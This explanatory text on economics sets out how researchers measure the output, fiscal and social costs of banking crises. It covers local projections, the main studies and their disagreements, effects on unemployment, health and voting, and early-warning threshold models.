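Published estimates of the cost of a banking crisis range from almost nothing to more than a year's GDP. Much of that range exists because economists measure different things. GDP figures for an invented country whose banking crisis begins in year 1 show how much the usual measures can differ.

| Year | GDP | Earlier trend | Similar countries without a crisis |
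|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 98 | 103 | 101 |
| 2 | 95 | 106 | 102 |
| 3 | 96 | 109 | 104 |
| 4 | 98 | 112 | 106 |
| 5 | 101 | 115 | 108 |

The trend column extends the country's pre-crisis growth of 3 points a year. The similar countries grew more slowly than that because the world economy weakened at the same time.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fall from peak to trough | 100 to 95 | 5 percent |
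| Time to regain the peak | Year 0 to year 5 | 5 years |
| Cumulative gap from trend, years 1 to 4 | (5 + 11 + 13 + 14) / 103 | 42 percent of a year's GDP |
| Difference from similar countries in year 4 | 98 against 106 | About 8 percent |

The fall from peak to trough leaves out the growth the country would otherwise have had. If GDP had stayed at 100 for four years, this measure would show no loss. The time to regain the peak has a similar weakness, since the country counts as recovered in year 5 even though GDP is still 14 points below its old trend.

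The cumulative gap includes missing growth, but it looks much larger than the other measures because it adds up four years of shortfalls. Here, 42 percent means that GDP averaged about 10 percent below its trend over the four years.

### Local projections

Many recent studies compare what happened after crises with what happened at other times, using a method called local projections, which Òscar Jordà introduced in 2005. To estimate the loss *h* years after an onset in year *t*, a researcher fits this equation to all the country-years in the data:

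log GDP(*t* + *h*) − log GDP(*t* − 1) = *a* + *b* × crisis(*t*) + controls + error.

The left side approximates GDP growth from the year before the onset to *h* years after it. For the invented country and *h* = 3, that is growth from year 0 to year 4. The researcher calculates the same figure for every other country-year, including those without a crisis.

The crisis variable is 1 if a crisis began in year *t* and 0 otherwise. The term *a* accounts for each country's usual growth rate, and the controls account for recent conditions, such as the growth of GDP and credit over the previous three years. The coefficient *b* is the average difference in growth between country-years in which a crisis began and otherwise similar ones without a crisis onset. The researcher estimates *b* separately for each value of *h* to show how the loss changes over time.

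A researcher can also add year effects, which limit the comparison to countries in the same year. The invented country's GDP might look about 13 percent too low by year 4 without them, because in ordinary times it would have reached 112. Adding year effects reduces the estimated loss to about 8 percent, because other countries were struggling too. Year effects remove the effect of worldwide recessions, but if a crisis abroad caused the recession, they also remove part of the damage from crises.

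### Estimates of depth and recovery time

*The Aftermath of Financial Crises* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2009) found that output fell by an average of more than 9 percent in severe crises. *Recovery from Financial Crises* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2014) tracked GDP per person through 100 systemic banking crises between 1857 and 2013. GDP per person took about eight years on average to regain its earlier level, with a median of six and a half. In 43 to 45 percent of cases, depending on the draft of the paper, output began to recover and then fell again (a "double dip").

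A country can regain its old peak without making up the lost output. In *Growth Dynamics* (2008), Valerie Cerra and Sweta Saxena examined output after the crises on Caprio and Klingebiel's list and found large, persistent falls. The loss can be permanent even if growth recovers. If the invented country grew by 3 points a year from year 5 onwards, its growth would look healthy, but its output would stay 14 points below its old trend.

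Laeven and Valencia measure lost output as the cumulative gap between actual GDP and its pre-crisis trend over the year a crisis begins and the next three years. They fit a smooth trend to as many as 20 years of GDP before the crisis and extend it at its average growth rate. The median loss is 31.8 percent of a year's GDP in high-income countries and 10.8 percent in low- and middle-income ones, or an average of about 8 and 3 percent a year over the four years.

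Crises also last longer in high-income countries, where they often reach the database's five-year cap. Most crises in poorer countries end within four years. Laeven and Valencia suggest that large financial systems take longer to repair and do more damage when they fail. They add that rich governments can cushion the economy with spending and low interest rates, which may make them slower to restructure their banks.

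Jamilov and colleagues used local projections to follow GDP after bank runs. After a systemic run, GDP was 4.7 percent lower than expected in the same year and 9.4 percent lower two years later. After four years, GDP was 8.6 percent lower and bank credit was about 31 percent lower. The GDP loss after non-systemic runs was only about 3 percent. Losses after systemic runs were about twice as large in countries where companies depend heavily on banks as in those where companies can more easily sell bonds and shares.

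Crises confined to part of a country can also reduce economic activity. In *Regional Financial Crises*, Hoon, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied American states from 1870. They first identified years in which at least one of 25 chronologies listed an American crisis. They counted a state as distressed in such a year if, within a year of it, a bank in the state failed and the state's bank deposits or wholesale funding shrank. Economic activity in distressed states was about 4 percent lower a year later and still nearly 3 percent lower after five years.

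With year effects, the five-year loss was about 2.4 percent. That may understate the total damage, because Hoon and colleagues also found that distress in neighbouring states reduced a state's output. The seemingly unharmed states used for comparison may therefore have suffered too.

### The public cost

Laeven and Valencia measure fiscal cost by dividing each year's government spending on bank rescues by that year's GDP and adding up the results. The spending includes new capital, the running costs of agencies that manage bad loans, and payments on guarantees. The median is 6.7 percent of GDP in high-income countries and 7.5 percent in other countries. The figure is missing for more than a third of episodes, mostly in poorer countries, so the 7.5 percent median is less certain.

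A crisis can cause large losses even when no fiscal cost is recorded. Lebanon's 2019 crisis has no such record, but the IMF estimated the losses in the country's financial system at about $70 billion, more than three times its GDP in 2022. The government had frozen deposits, which left savers to bear much of the cost.

Even a complete record of rescue spending omits most of the damage to public finances. Reinhart and Rogoff found that government debt, adjusted for inflation, rose by an average of 86 percent in the major crises since the Second World War. For a government that owed 50 percent of GDP, that would mean new debt equal to 43 percent of pre-crisis GDP. A rescue costing 7 percent of GDP would explain only about a sixth of the increase. They attribute most of the rise to other causes, especially the collapse of tax revenue in the recession.

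A finance ministry that plans only for the cost of rescuing banks will borrow far more than it expected. A country can also lose a lot of output without spending much on its banks. Ireland lost output worth 107.7 percent of a year's GDP after 2008 and spent 37.6 percent of GDP on its banks. Equatorial Guinea lost 121.8 percent after 2015 but spent only 0.7 percent.

### Grading distress instead of marking crises

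Romer and Romer (2017), in *New Evidence on the Aftermath of Financial Crises in Advanced Countries*, estimated smaller losses using their 0-to-15 scale, which they built from OECD reports written at the time.

The scale measures how much harder or more expensive it has become for banks to lend. A grade of 1 means minor strains with no significant effect on the economy. Grades from 7 to 9 are "moderate" crises, in which severe banking problems are central to the country's economic performance. Germany received a 2 for late 1974, Sweden an 8 for early 1993 and Japan a 13 for late 1998.

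The Romers then used local projections with the grade in place of the usual 0 or 1 for whether a crisis occurred. GDP fell by about 6 percent at its lowest point after a crisis at the bottom of the moderate range. When they gave less weight to countries whose output is generally volatile, the estimated loss was only 4 percent. A few cases also had a large influence, and leaving out Greece alone reduced the estimate by more than a percentage point.

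### Why the estimates differ

The main estimates differ in their samples as well as in how they measure the loss.

| Study | Sample | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reinhart and Rogoff | Severe crises, mainly since the Second World War | Over 9 percent from peak to trough |
| Laeven and Valencia | Banking crises worldwide, 1970–2025 | Median of 31.8 percent (high-income) or 10.8 percent (others), added up over four years |
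| Jamilov and colleagues | 83 systemic runs with enough data, from a list that starts in 1800 | About 9 percent after four years |
| Baron and colleagues | Falls of at least 30 percent in bank shares, 46 countries, 1870–2016 | 3.4 percent after three years |
| Hoon and colleagues | Local distress in 48 American states since 1870 | About 4 percent after one year |
| Romer and Romer | 24 advanced countries, 1967–2012 | About 6 percent at the lowest point, or 4 percent with other methods |

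The grading scale explains little of the gap between the Romers' loss estimates and the others. When the Romers applied existing crisis chronologies to the same countries and years, the average loss was not dramatically different. Their sample probably matters more, because it excludes poor countries and the Great Depression, whereas Jamilov and colleagues list 26 systemic runs between 1929 and 1931 alone. Within the Romers' sample, estimates for the years before 2007 were also somewhat smaller than those that included the global financial crisis.

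How researchers measure the loss can reverse the ranking of countries. The Romers note that earlier studies generally found milder aftermaths in advanced countries, but Laeven and Valencia's output losses are much larger there. Many of the high-income crises began in 2008, after years of strong growth, which makes the projected output trend steep and may partly explain the larger losses.

Fitting the trend to years of weak output can also hide a loss. Laeven and Valencia record an output loss of zero for Ukraine's 2008 crisis, although GDP fell by about 15 percent in 2009. The 20 years before the crisis included the economic collapse of the 1990s, so GDP in 2009 was probably still above the projected trend. Laeven and Valencia say the measure is mainly useful for comparing the relative size of losses, and that changing the years used for the trend alters the losses but not the ranking of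 crises.

The date assigned to a crisis can change the estimated loss for a single country by several percentage points. If a chronology put the invented country's crisis in year 2, the comparison would start from a GDP of 98, after the first fall. By year 4, GDP would be back at 98 while similar countries had grown by 5 percent, so the estimated loss would be 5 percent rather than 8. But the Romers' results with other chronologies suggest that in advanced countries such errors do not change the average estimate much.

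### How much of the loss did the crisis cause?

All these estimates describe losses that followed a crisis, but the crisis may not have caused them. A recession makes borrowers default, and the defaults weaken banks. If a fall in exports closes factories and then ruins the banks that lent to them, then in a simple comparison, the whole recession will appear to result from the bank failures.

In their main estimate, the Romers assumed that when financial distress and a fall in output appeared in the same half-year, the distress had caused the fall. When they instead assumed that the fall had caused the distress, and counted only later losses, the maximum loss of output dropped from about 6 percent to about 4 percent. The truth probably lies between the two assumptions, but neither rules out some other shock that hurt banks immediately and the rest of the economy later.

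Laeven and Valencia warn that their figures measure output losses around banking crises and may include the effects of several shocks. Their latest update includes crises in the oil exporters Angola, Azerbaijan, Chad and Equatorial Guinea, all of which began soon after oil prices collapsed in late 2014. Azerbaijan's recorded output loss is 90.5 percent of a year's GDP, but cheaper oil would have cut its income even if every bank had stayed sound.

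One way to isolate the effect of a financial crisis is to compare recessions that included one with recessions that did not. Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2011), in *When Credit Bites Back*, studied more than 200 recessions in 14 advanced countries and found larger output losses in those with a financial crisis. Hoon and colleagues found the same pattern in American states, where activity fell by about 14 percent after nationwide financial crises and 8 percent after recessions without financial distress. If a recession would have happened anyway, the crisis added about 6 percentage points, less than half of the total decline. Even that estimate could be too high, because the worst recessions are the most likely to cause bank failures.

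Jamilov and colleagues looked for runs that had no economic cause, such as those that began with a false rumour. They found 27 systemic runs with no recorded trouble in the economy or the banks, and GDP was still about 5.1 percent lower afterwards. This is some of the best evidence that runs do harm themselves, since a false rumour could only cause a recession through the run it starts. But the group is small, and these runs may have had economic causes that nobody recorded.

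Their comparison between systemic and non-systemic runs is weaker evidence of causation. A run counts as systemic if deposits fall at any point up to a year after it, and a recession can itself reduce deposits, so some runs may be classed as systemic because a recession followed. Deposits also fell in many years without a run, but GDP was only about 4 percent lower four years later. Falling deposits alone therefore do not explain the 9 percent, though a run combined with a deep recession might.

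Baron and colleagues compare bank shares with the shares of other companies. This only partly solves the problem. Both should drop when investors expect a recession, but investors may expect a particular recession to hurt banks more than other companies.

### Booms that inflate the trend

A credit boom can make the loss look larger by raising the GDP path used for comparison. Suppose lending had pushed the invented country's GDP 3 points above a sustainable level by year 0 and had raised its growth from 2 points a year to 3. A sustainable path would have run from 97 in year 0 to 105 in year 4. Measured against that path, the cumulative loss is 21 percent of a year's GDP, half the original estimate.

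Researchers can't simply correct for this because nobody observes the sustainable path. Jordà and colleagues found that recessions were deeper and recoveries slower after expansions with more borrowing. That could mean debt does lasting damage, or that output had further to fall because the boom had raised it so high. Jamilov and colleagues control for growth in the three years before the crisis, but this helps only with booms short enough to show up in those years.

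The right output path to measure losses against depends on what the estimate is for. Someone deciding how much growth to give up to prevent crises should not count the end of an unsustainable boom as a loss. A finance minister whose budget relies on taxes from the boom has to replace all the lost revenue, whether or not the boom was sustainable.

### The range of outcomes

The average loss is a poor guide to how large a loss a government should prepare for. Laeven and Valencia's table lists output losses for 146 of its 164 episodes, including borderline cases in the total.

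| Output loss over four years, as a share of a year's GDP | Episodes |
|---|---|
| None | 42 |
| Up to 25 percent | 32 |
| 25 to 50 percent | 37 |
| 50 to 100 percent | 25 |
| More than 100 percent | 10 |

The median output loss is 24 percent of a year's GDP and the mean is 32 percent. The mean is the right figure for expected cost because it reflects the size of the largest losses. The 15 worst episodes, about a tenth of all episodes, each cost more than 90 percent of a year's GDP and together account for over a third of all losses. A government that prepared for the mean loss would have been short of money in about four crises out of ten, and the worst crisis cost more than four times the mean.

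Recovery times vary just as much. In Reinhart and Rogoff's list, GDP per person fell by 1.8 percent in Britain's crisis of 1866 and took two years to regain its peak. In Australia's crisis of 1893, it fell by 28 percent and took 20 years to recover. A pension fund or government that could survive an eight-year slump might not survive a 20-year one.

Large losses also do disproportionate harm. A government can usually borrow to cover a shortfall of 5 percent of GDP, but at 30 percent lenders may refuse, forcing it to cut spending during the recession. Ten losses of 5 percent therefore do less harm than one of 50 percent, although they count equally in the average.

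Romer and Romer compared GDP in each severe episode with a forecast based on its earlier path. Output in Norway and the United States fell only slightly short of the forecast after their crises of the early 1990s, while output in Japan and Turkey fell much further short. Differences in how severe the distress became and how long it lasted accounted for between a third and a half of the variation in these shortfalls, but a forecaster knows neither at the start of a crisis.

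Forecasters can see before a crisis how much room a government has to respond. Romer and Romer (2017), in *Why Some Times Are Different*, found that output fell by less than 1 percent after a crisis if a country had low public debt and interest rates that the central bank could still cut. It fell by almost 10 percent if the country had neither. Countries with more room responded more aggressively, and their financial distress ended sooner. They may also have been better governed in other ways, so policy may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a heavily indebted country with interest rates near zero should prepare for a much larger loss than the average.

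## Estimating the social costs

Banking crises put people out of work, and they can also affect their health, their children's schooling and how they vote. Crisis chronologies such as Laeven and Valencia's rarely record these effects, so a researcher studying unemployment or infant deaths has to get those figures from other sources.

### Joining crisis dates to social data

For annual statistics such as unemployment, the researcher matches each country-year in the crisis data to the same country-year in the social data. This is harder when the social data have gaps. Household surveys of poverty may be three or more years apart, so they can miss a short, severe rise.

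Election data have similar gaps. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) combines a list of 103 systemic banking crises with the results of 827 national elections in 20 advanced economies from 1870 to 2014. It uses the most recent result for years without an election, so one election can count several times.

A one-year error in the crisis date changes how much weight an election gets. Funke and colleagues date a Swedish crisis to 1990, while Greenwood and colleagues date it to 1991. Right-wing populist parties won less than 1 percent of the Swedish vote in 1988, 6.8 percent in 1991 and about 1 percent in 1994. The 1991 result counts for three of the five years after a 1990 onset, but only two of the five years after a 1991 onset.

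### How event studies work

An event study measures an outcome in each year before and after an event and compares it with the same outcome in places or times that the event affected less. The local projections used to estimate output losses are one form of event study. *Lives versus Livelihoods* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues, 2025) uses another form to estimate how the American recession of 2007 to 2009 affected deaths.

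They divided the United States into 741 local labour markets and fitted this equation to data from 2003 to 2016:

log death rate(*c*, *t*) = *β*(*t*) × shock(*c*) + area effect(*c*) + year effect(*t*) + error.

The shock is the rise in area *c*'s unemployment rate between 2007 and 2009, in percentage points. The area effect accounts for lasting differences between areas, such as in their populations' health, and the year effect accounts for anything that changed equally everywhere, such as a new medicine. The coefficient *β*(*t*) measures how much more the death rate had changed since 2006 in harder-hit areas.

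Suppose unemployment rose by 3 points in one area and 7 in another, and by 2009 the death rate in the second had fallen by 2 percent relative to the first. Unemployment rose by 4 more points in the second area, so *β* is −2/4, or −0.5 percent per point.

This estimate captures the recession's effect only if nothing else that affects deaths changed in the same areas at the same time. Finkelstein and colleagues found that before 2006, death rates had been rising slightly in the areas that later suffered most, relative to the others. If that trend would have continued without the recession, their method understates the later fall in deaths.

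As in the estimates of lost output, the year effects remove any harm common to every area, such as a nationwide rise in deaths after the stock market crash. Economists call this the "missing intercept" problem, and it affects any study that compares harder-hit places with others in the same country.

### Unemployment

Reinhart and Rogoff found that after severe banking crises the unemployment rate rose by an average of about 7 percentage points over nearly five years. The average covers 14 episodes, including the Great Depression in the United States, when the rate rose by more than 20 points. Without that episode the average would be about 6 points, and the rate rose by less than 7 points in nine of the 14.

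Part of that rise would have happened in any recession. *Labor Market Anatomy of a Macroeconomic Crisis* (Donovan, Lu et al., 2023) compares 292 recessions in 57 countries. Unemployment rose by 2.5 percentage points more in recessions with a systemic financial crisis than in the average recession without any crisis. In the worst tenth of recessions, it rose by at least 7 points.

A government planning its unemployment benefits needs to budget for the full 7-point rise in unemployment. But if the country would have had a recession anyway, the rise it should count when estimating the value of preventing a crisis is closer to 2.5 points than to 7.

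Financial crises hurt young people the most. Donovan and colleagues found that unemployment rose by 1 percentage point more among young workers than among the middle-aged in a typical recession, but by 5 points more in a financial crisis. Less educated workers also did worse than average. Long-term unemployment, lasting a year or more, hardly changed in typical recessions but rose by as much as 4 points in crises.

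Labour laws affect how long unemployment stays high after a banking crisis. *Banking crises, labor reforms, and unemployment* (Bernal-Verdugo, Furceri and Guillaume, 2013) covers 97 countries from 1980 to 2008. Where firms could hire and fire easily, unemployment rose sharply after a crisis but soon fell again. In countries with stricter rules, it rose less at first but stayed high for much longer. A forecast of unemployment in the first year after a crisis could therefore rank two countries in the opposite order from a forecast for the fifth year.

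*After the Fall* (2010) reports that in five advanced economies that had severe crises, median unemployment was about 5 percentage points higher in the decade after the crisis than in the decade before. A sustained increase of that size is a heavier burden than a brief 7-point rise.

The Boston Fed's *The Historical Effects of Banking Distress on Economic Activity* finds that banking problems short of a systemic crisis, such as the American savings and loan failures of the 1980s, also persistently raised unemployment.

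### Poverty and schooling

Unemployment is a poor measure of hardship in countries where few people can afford to be out of work. Reinhart and Rogoff found that, among the crises they compared, unemployment rose least in Malaysia and Indonesia, although Indonesia's GDP fell by about 13 percent in 1998. They suggest that wages fell instead, and that people without a safety net took whatever work they could find. Official unemployment figures also leave out people who have some work but not enough.

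Poverty in Indonesia rose far more than unemployment did. In *Evolution of Poverty during the Crisis in Indonesia* (2003), Asep Suryahadi, Sudarno Sumarto and Lant Pritchett estimated that the poverty rate rose from about 15 percent in mid-1997 to about 33 percent near the end of 1998. They compared Indonesia before and after the crisis, not with a similar country that escaped it, so the increase also includes the effect of a severe drought that pushed up food prices. The estimate depends heavily on how researchers adjust for inflation, because food prices rose faster than other prices and poor families spend most of their money on food.

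Financial crises can reduce or increase schooling. Duncan Thomas and colleagues, in *Education in a Crisis* (2004), found that Indonesian households cut their spending on education, the poorest most of all. Poor families tended to protect the schooling of older children at the expense of younger ones. But Norbert Schady found no fall in school attendance during Peru's crisis of 1988 to 1992, and the children who lived through it completed more schooling. A crisis makes school harder to afford, but it also leaves fewer jobs to draw children out of school. A forecaster would need to know which effect is stronger in a given country, and the average across countries won't help much with that.

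### Infant deaths in poorer countries

*Aggregate Income Shocks and Infant Mortality in the Developing World* (Baird, Friedman and Schady, 2011) used data on 1.7 million births in 59 developing countries to test whether babies were more likely to die if they were born when their country's GDP per person was low.

A working-paper version, *Aggregate income shocks and infant mortality in the developing world* (2007), reports that a one-unit fall in the logarithm of GDP was associated with between 18 and 44 more infant deaths per 1,000 births. A one-unit fall means GDP drops by 63 percent, which almost never happens. For a 10 percent drop, the same estimates imply about 2 to 5 more infant deaths per 1,000 births, or roughly 1,900 to 4,600 more in a country with a million births a year.

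These results barely changed when the economists controlled for wars, weather, women's education and which women were having children. Girls' deaths rose more than boys' when GDP fell, which suggests that some struggling families put their sons first.

*Infant mortality over the business cycle in the developing world* (Baird, Friedman and Schady, 2007) reports a link between infant mortality and the business cycle that is particularly strong during large contractions. It roughly estimates more than a million excess deaths from such contractions since 1980.

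None of these figures is specific to banking crises, so a forecaster first has to estimate how much a crisis lowers GDP. Laeven and Valencia's median output loss in poorer countries, about 3 percent a year over four years, implies around 0.5 to 1.3 more infant deaths per 1,000 births each year. That calculation assumes that slower growth than expected raises infant mortality as much as a fall in income does.

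### Why suicides can rise while total deaths fall

In rich countries, recessions can reduce the number of deaths. Finkelstein and colleagues found that each percentage-point rise in an area's unemployment rate between 2007 and 2009 lowered its death rate by 0.50 percent, with a standard error of 0.15. The average rise of 4.6 points therefore lowered the death rate by 2.3 percent a year. The reduction seems to have lasted at least ten years, although the later estimates are less certain. Of the more than 300 experts the researchers surveyed, half expected the recession to have raised the death rate and 27 percent expected a fall.

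*The public health effect of economic crises and alternative policy responses* (Stuckler et al., 2009) compared changes in unemployment and deaths in 26 European Union countries from 1970 to 2007. It found that when unemployment rose, deaths from some causes rose and deaths from others fell. The last column below gives its central estimates for the whole EU.

| Cause of death | Change for each one-point rise in unemployment | Deaths across the EU |
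|---|---|---|
| Suicide, under 65 | 0.79% more | 310 more |
| Homicide | 0.79% more | 40 more |
| Road accidents | 1.39% fewer | 630 fewer |

People drive less in a recession, and the lives saved on the roads outnumber the additional suicides and homicides by almost two to one. When unemployment rose by more than 3 percentage points, however, suicides among people under 65 rose by 4.45 percent and deaths from alcohol abuse by 28 percent, or about 5,200 additional deaths in all. Even if road deaths fell by four times the amount in the table, the reduction would offset only about half of these additional deaths.

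Diseases of old age affect total deaths much more than suicide does. Cardiovascular disease caused 34 percent of American deaths before the recession. Finkelstein and colleagues found that deaths from it fell by 0.65 percent for each percentage point rise in unemployment, which alone cuts total deaths by about 0.2 percent. Suicide accounts for only one or two percent of deaths in most rich countries, so a 0.79 percent rise in suicides adds about 0.01 percent to total deaths.

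The recession mostly prolonged the lives of people who had not lost a job. Nearly three quarters of the avoided deaths were among people aged 65 or over. Finkelstein and colleagues found little evidence that people took up healthier habits, which had been a popular explanation. They think cleaner air from slower factories and traffic explains at least a fifth of the reduction in deaths, and possibly all of it.

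Losing a job is still bad for health. *Financial crisis, austerity, and health in Europe* (Karanikolos, Mladovsky and colleagues, 2013), a review of earlier research, reports that 34 percent of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16 percent of those in work. A recession can harm the unemployed badly and still lower the national death rate, because they are a small group and mostly of an age when few people die. Some of the harm may also come after the ten years that Finkelstein and colleagues studied. They cite evidence that people who enter the job market during a recession have higher death rates decades later.

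The American and European results on suicide conflict. Finkelstein and colleagues found that suicides fell by 1.7 percent between 2010 and 2016 for each percentage-point rise in unemployment. Their method can't detect a rise in despair that affected the whole country equally, so suicides could have risen nationally but risen less in the hardest-hit areas. Earlier American studies that compared states' unemployment with suicides in the same year did find increases. The European evidence is not very strong either, because Stuckler and colleagues' estimated increase for people of all ages was 0.49 percent, with a 95 percent interval that just included zero.

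Government support may explain some of the differences between countries. When unemployment rose sharply in Finland and Sweden in the early 1990s, suicide rates kept falling. Karanikolos and colleagues point to both countries' spending on programmes to retrain unemployed people and help them find work. Stuckler and colleagues estimated that each extra $10 per person spent on such programmes reduced the effect of a one-point rise in unemployment on suicides by 0.038 percentage points. If that relationship held at higher spending, about $200 per person would cancel the effect. However, countries that spend this much also tend to have generous benefits and good health care.

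Karanikolos and colleagues also contrast Greece, Spain and Portugal, where suicides and infectious diseases became more common after budget cuts, with Iceland, where they found few or no effects on health. They say that Icelanders rejected austerity in a popular vote. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the referendums of 2010 and 2011 were about repaying the British and Dutch governments for a failed bank's deposits, and Iceland did cut its budget under an IMF programme. Iceland is also tiny and, unlike Greece, Spain and Portugal, which use the euro, has its own currency, whose fall in value helped its exporters.

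Access to alcohol also matters. During the Great Depression in the United States, when Prohibition made alcohol hard to get, suicides rose but total deaths fell. After the Soviet Union broke up, alcohol was cheap and plentiful, and death rates rose by as much as 20 percent in some of the new countries. Those countries had also lost their whole economic system, so their experience is a poor guide to the effects of a banking crisis.

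The size of the downturn may matter too. Finkelstein and colleagues cite a study of nearly three dozen countries over 200 years, which found that death rates fell in small recessions and rose in large ones. They found no such reversal within the United States, but unemployment there rose by an average of only 6.7 percentage points even in the hardest-hit quarter of areas.

### Voting after crises

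Funke and colleagues found that the average vote share of far-right parties rose from about 6 percent in the five years before a crisis to about 10 percent in the five years after. The far left made no significant gain. Street protests increased, and government majorities shrank.

The best-known estimate in "Going to Extremes" is a 30 percent increase in the far-right vote after a financial crisis. It comes from local projections that control for economic growth and inflation. From a starting share of 6 percent, that is a gain of only about 2 percentage points, whereas a rise from 6 to 10 percent would be an increase of about two thirds. A simpler regression gives a gain of 4.9 points for the full period and 3.8 for the years since the Second World War, with standard errors of 2.3 and 1.1 respectively. A gain of between 2 and 5 points seems a fair reading.

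They found little or no change in voting after ordinary recessions, and much weaker effects after equally deep slumps without a banking crisis, so the depth of the recession doesn't seem to explain the result. The effect also appears to be temporary. Cohen-Setton, summarizing the research for the think tank Bruegel, reports that far-right voting was no longer significantly different from its historical average a decade after a crisis.

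Newer research suggests that the right gains more generally. In *Electoral responses to economic crises* (2025), Yotam Margalit and Omer Solodoch examined 24 countries over more than half a century. Voters turned against the party in power when the crisis began, and they came to care more about issues on which they usually prefer the right. When a centre-right party was in charge, its disappointed voters often moved to nationalist parties rather than to the left. This helped keep the centre-right in power, so a forecaster who looks only at which side governs could miss the shift to nationalist parties.

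The strongest evidence that bank failures themselves change votes comes from Germany in 1931. In *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization*, Doerr, Gissler and colleagues compared towns that were more and less exposed to Danatbank, the country's second-largest bank, which collapsed that July. Incomes fell by 14 percent on average, and by a further 7.8 percentage points in the exposed towns.

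Exposure to Danatbank raised the Nazi vote by as much as 2.9 percentage points between September 1930 and July 1932, about 15 percent of the party's average gain. In towns with a history of anti-Semitism, it raised the vote by 6 points. Exposed towns had been no more likely to vote for the Nazis before the bank failed, so it's unlikely that Danatbank had done more business in places already turning to the party. This estimate also has a missing intercept, so it leaves out any votes the Nazis gained nationwide because of the banking crisis.

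Danatbank and Dresdner Bank both failed in the summer of 1931. The two failures did similar economic damage, but Dresdner's did not bring the same surge in Nazi votes. Danatbank had a well-known Jewish manager, Jakob Goldschmidt, whom newspapers and Nazi propaganda blamed for the crisis. Who gets blamed can matter as much as how much money people lose, but no crisis dataset records it.

Politics can also cause crises. In *The Political Economy of Financial Crises*, Calomiris and Jaremski (2026) argue that governments create financial instability through subsidized credit, state guarantees for banks and their own borrowing. If polarized countries are more likely to adopt such policies, polarization may contribute to both a crisis and some of the political trouble that follows it. This is a bigger problem for comparisons between countries than for Doerr and colleagues' comparison of towns under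 one government.

### From a crisis probability to a social cost

A forecaster can combine these estimates with the probability of a crisis. Greenwood and colleagues estimate that the probability of a crisis within three years is about 40 percent after debt and asset prices have both grown fast, and about 7 percent in normal times. The calculation below applies the rise in unemployment that Reinhart and Rogoff report, and Stuckler and colleagues' estimate for suicides, to a country with 1,000 suicides a year among people under 65.

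| Step | After a boom | Normal times |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crisis within three years | 40% | 7% |
| Multiplied by a 7-point rise in unemployment | 2.8 points | 0.5 points |
| Multiplied by 0.79% more suicides per point | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Expected additional suicides in a year | 22 | 4 |

These are averages across the possible outcomes, and neither is a likely outcome itself. On these estimates, the country will have either a crisis and about 55 more suicides a year, or no crisis and no increase. Health services planning for a crisis should prepare for the increase of 55 rather than the average of 22.

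Multiplying averages also gives the wrong estimate when harm starts only above a certain level. Stuckler and colleagues found that alcohol deaths rose by 28 percent when unemployment rose by more than 3 points. After a boom, there is a 40 percent chance of a crisis, which would raise unemployment by 7 points, so the expected increase in alcohol deaths is 40 percent of 28 percent, or about 11 percent. A forecaster who used the expected rise in unemployment, 2.8 points, would predict no increase in deaths because that is below the 3-point threshold.

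Every step adds uncertainty. If the errors are independent, the relative error of the result (its standard error divided by the estimate) is roughly the square root of the sum of the squared relative errors at each step. Suppose the standard errors are 10 points for the 40 percent probability and 1.5 points for the 7-point rise. The standard error of the suicide estimate, 0.32, is calculated from its published confidence interval.

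| Step | Estimate so far | Relative error of this step | Relative error so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crisis | 40% | 25% | 25% |
| Rise in unemployment | 2.8 points | 21% | 33% |
| Effect on suicides | 2.2% | 41% | 52% |

The 95 percent interval for the final figure runs from about zero to 4.5 percent. The effect on suicides was statistically significant on its own, but the two further steps add enough uncertainty that the forecaster can no longer rule out no effect.

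That interval assumes that each number is the right one to use, and choosing the wrong number is often the bigger problem. Replacing the 7 points with Donovan and colleagues' 2.5 reduces the expected increase in suicides after a boom from 2.2 to 0.8 percent. If we use Finkelstein and colleagues' estimate for all deaths instead of the one for suicides, the same 2.8 points of unemployment would lower the death rate by 1.4 percent.

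The American estimate does not establish that banking crises save lives, because it compares areas within one country and leaves out any harm common to all of them. It also depends on conditions that vary between countries. If cleaner air explains most of the effect, a recession would reduce mortality less in a country with little pollution.

Stuckler and colleagues' estimate may not apply to financial crises either. It reflects short-term responses to all changes in unemployment, mostly in ordinary recessions, while the 7-point rise in unemployment took nearly five years on average. Long-term unemployment is much more common after a crisis, and its effects on health could be worse. For Indonesia in 1997, any calculation based on unemployment would have predicted very little harm, because most of the damage came through wages and prices.

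A forecaster can avoid some of these problems by using studies that directly estimate the effect of crises on the social outcome. For example, Funke and colleagues estimate that far-right parties gained 3.8 points after crises since the Second World War. Multiplying this by the 40 percent probability of a crisis after a boom gives an expected gain of 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 points in normal times. With the same assumed error in the probability, the relative error is about 38 percent instead of 52, and none of the estimate comes from ordinary recessions. But the data come entirely from advanced economies, so the estimate is a weak guide to how people in Indonesia or Peru would vote.

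## Warning models based on credit, asset prices and bank accounts

The calculations above used a 40 percent chance of a crisis after a boom. That figure comes from an early-warning model, which is a rule or statistical model that turns current data into a crisis probability or an alarm. The simplest of these models are rules that use one indicator at a time.

### Threshold signals

Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, proposed a system in which an indicator signals a possible currency crisis within the next 24 months when it passes a threshold. Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, rebuilt the system at the Federal Reserve and tested it on more countries.

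The first step is to date the crises. Edison built an index from the monthly fall in a country's currency and its loss of foreign exchange reserves, weighting the two so that they were equally volatile. Edison counted a crisis when the index was more than 2.5 standard deviations above its average. Including reserves lets the index detect attacks on a currency that the central bank fought off.

The second step is to set a threshold for each indicator, such as exports or the ratio of the money supply to reserves. The threshold is a percentile of each country's history, so the cutoff differs between countries. If the threshold is the worst 10 percent of months, exports have to fall by 0.8 percent over a year to trigger a signal in South Korea and by 6.5 percent in Mexico. Reserves have to fall by about 9 percent in Thailand and almost 50 percent in Mexico.

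The third step is to sort every month into one of four cells. The numbers below are for an imaginary country with 300 months of data and two crises, which gives it 48 pre-crisis months.

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A = 18 | B = 12 |
| No signal | C = 30 | D = 240 |

The noise-to-signal ratio divides the share of calm months with a signal by the share of pre-crisis months with a signal:

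(B / (B + D)) / (A / (A + C)) = (12 / 252) / (18 / 48) = 0.13.

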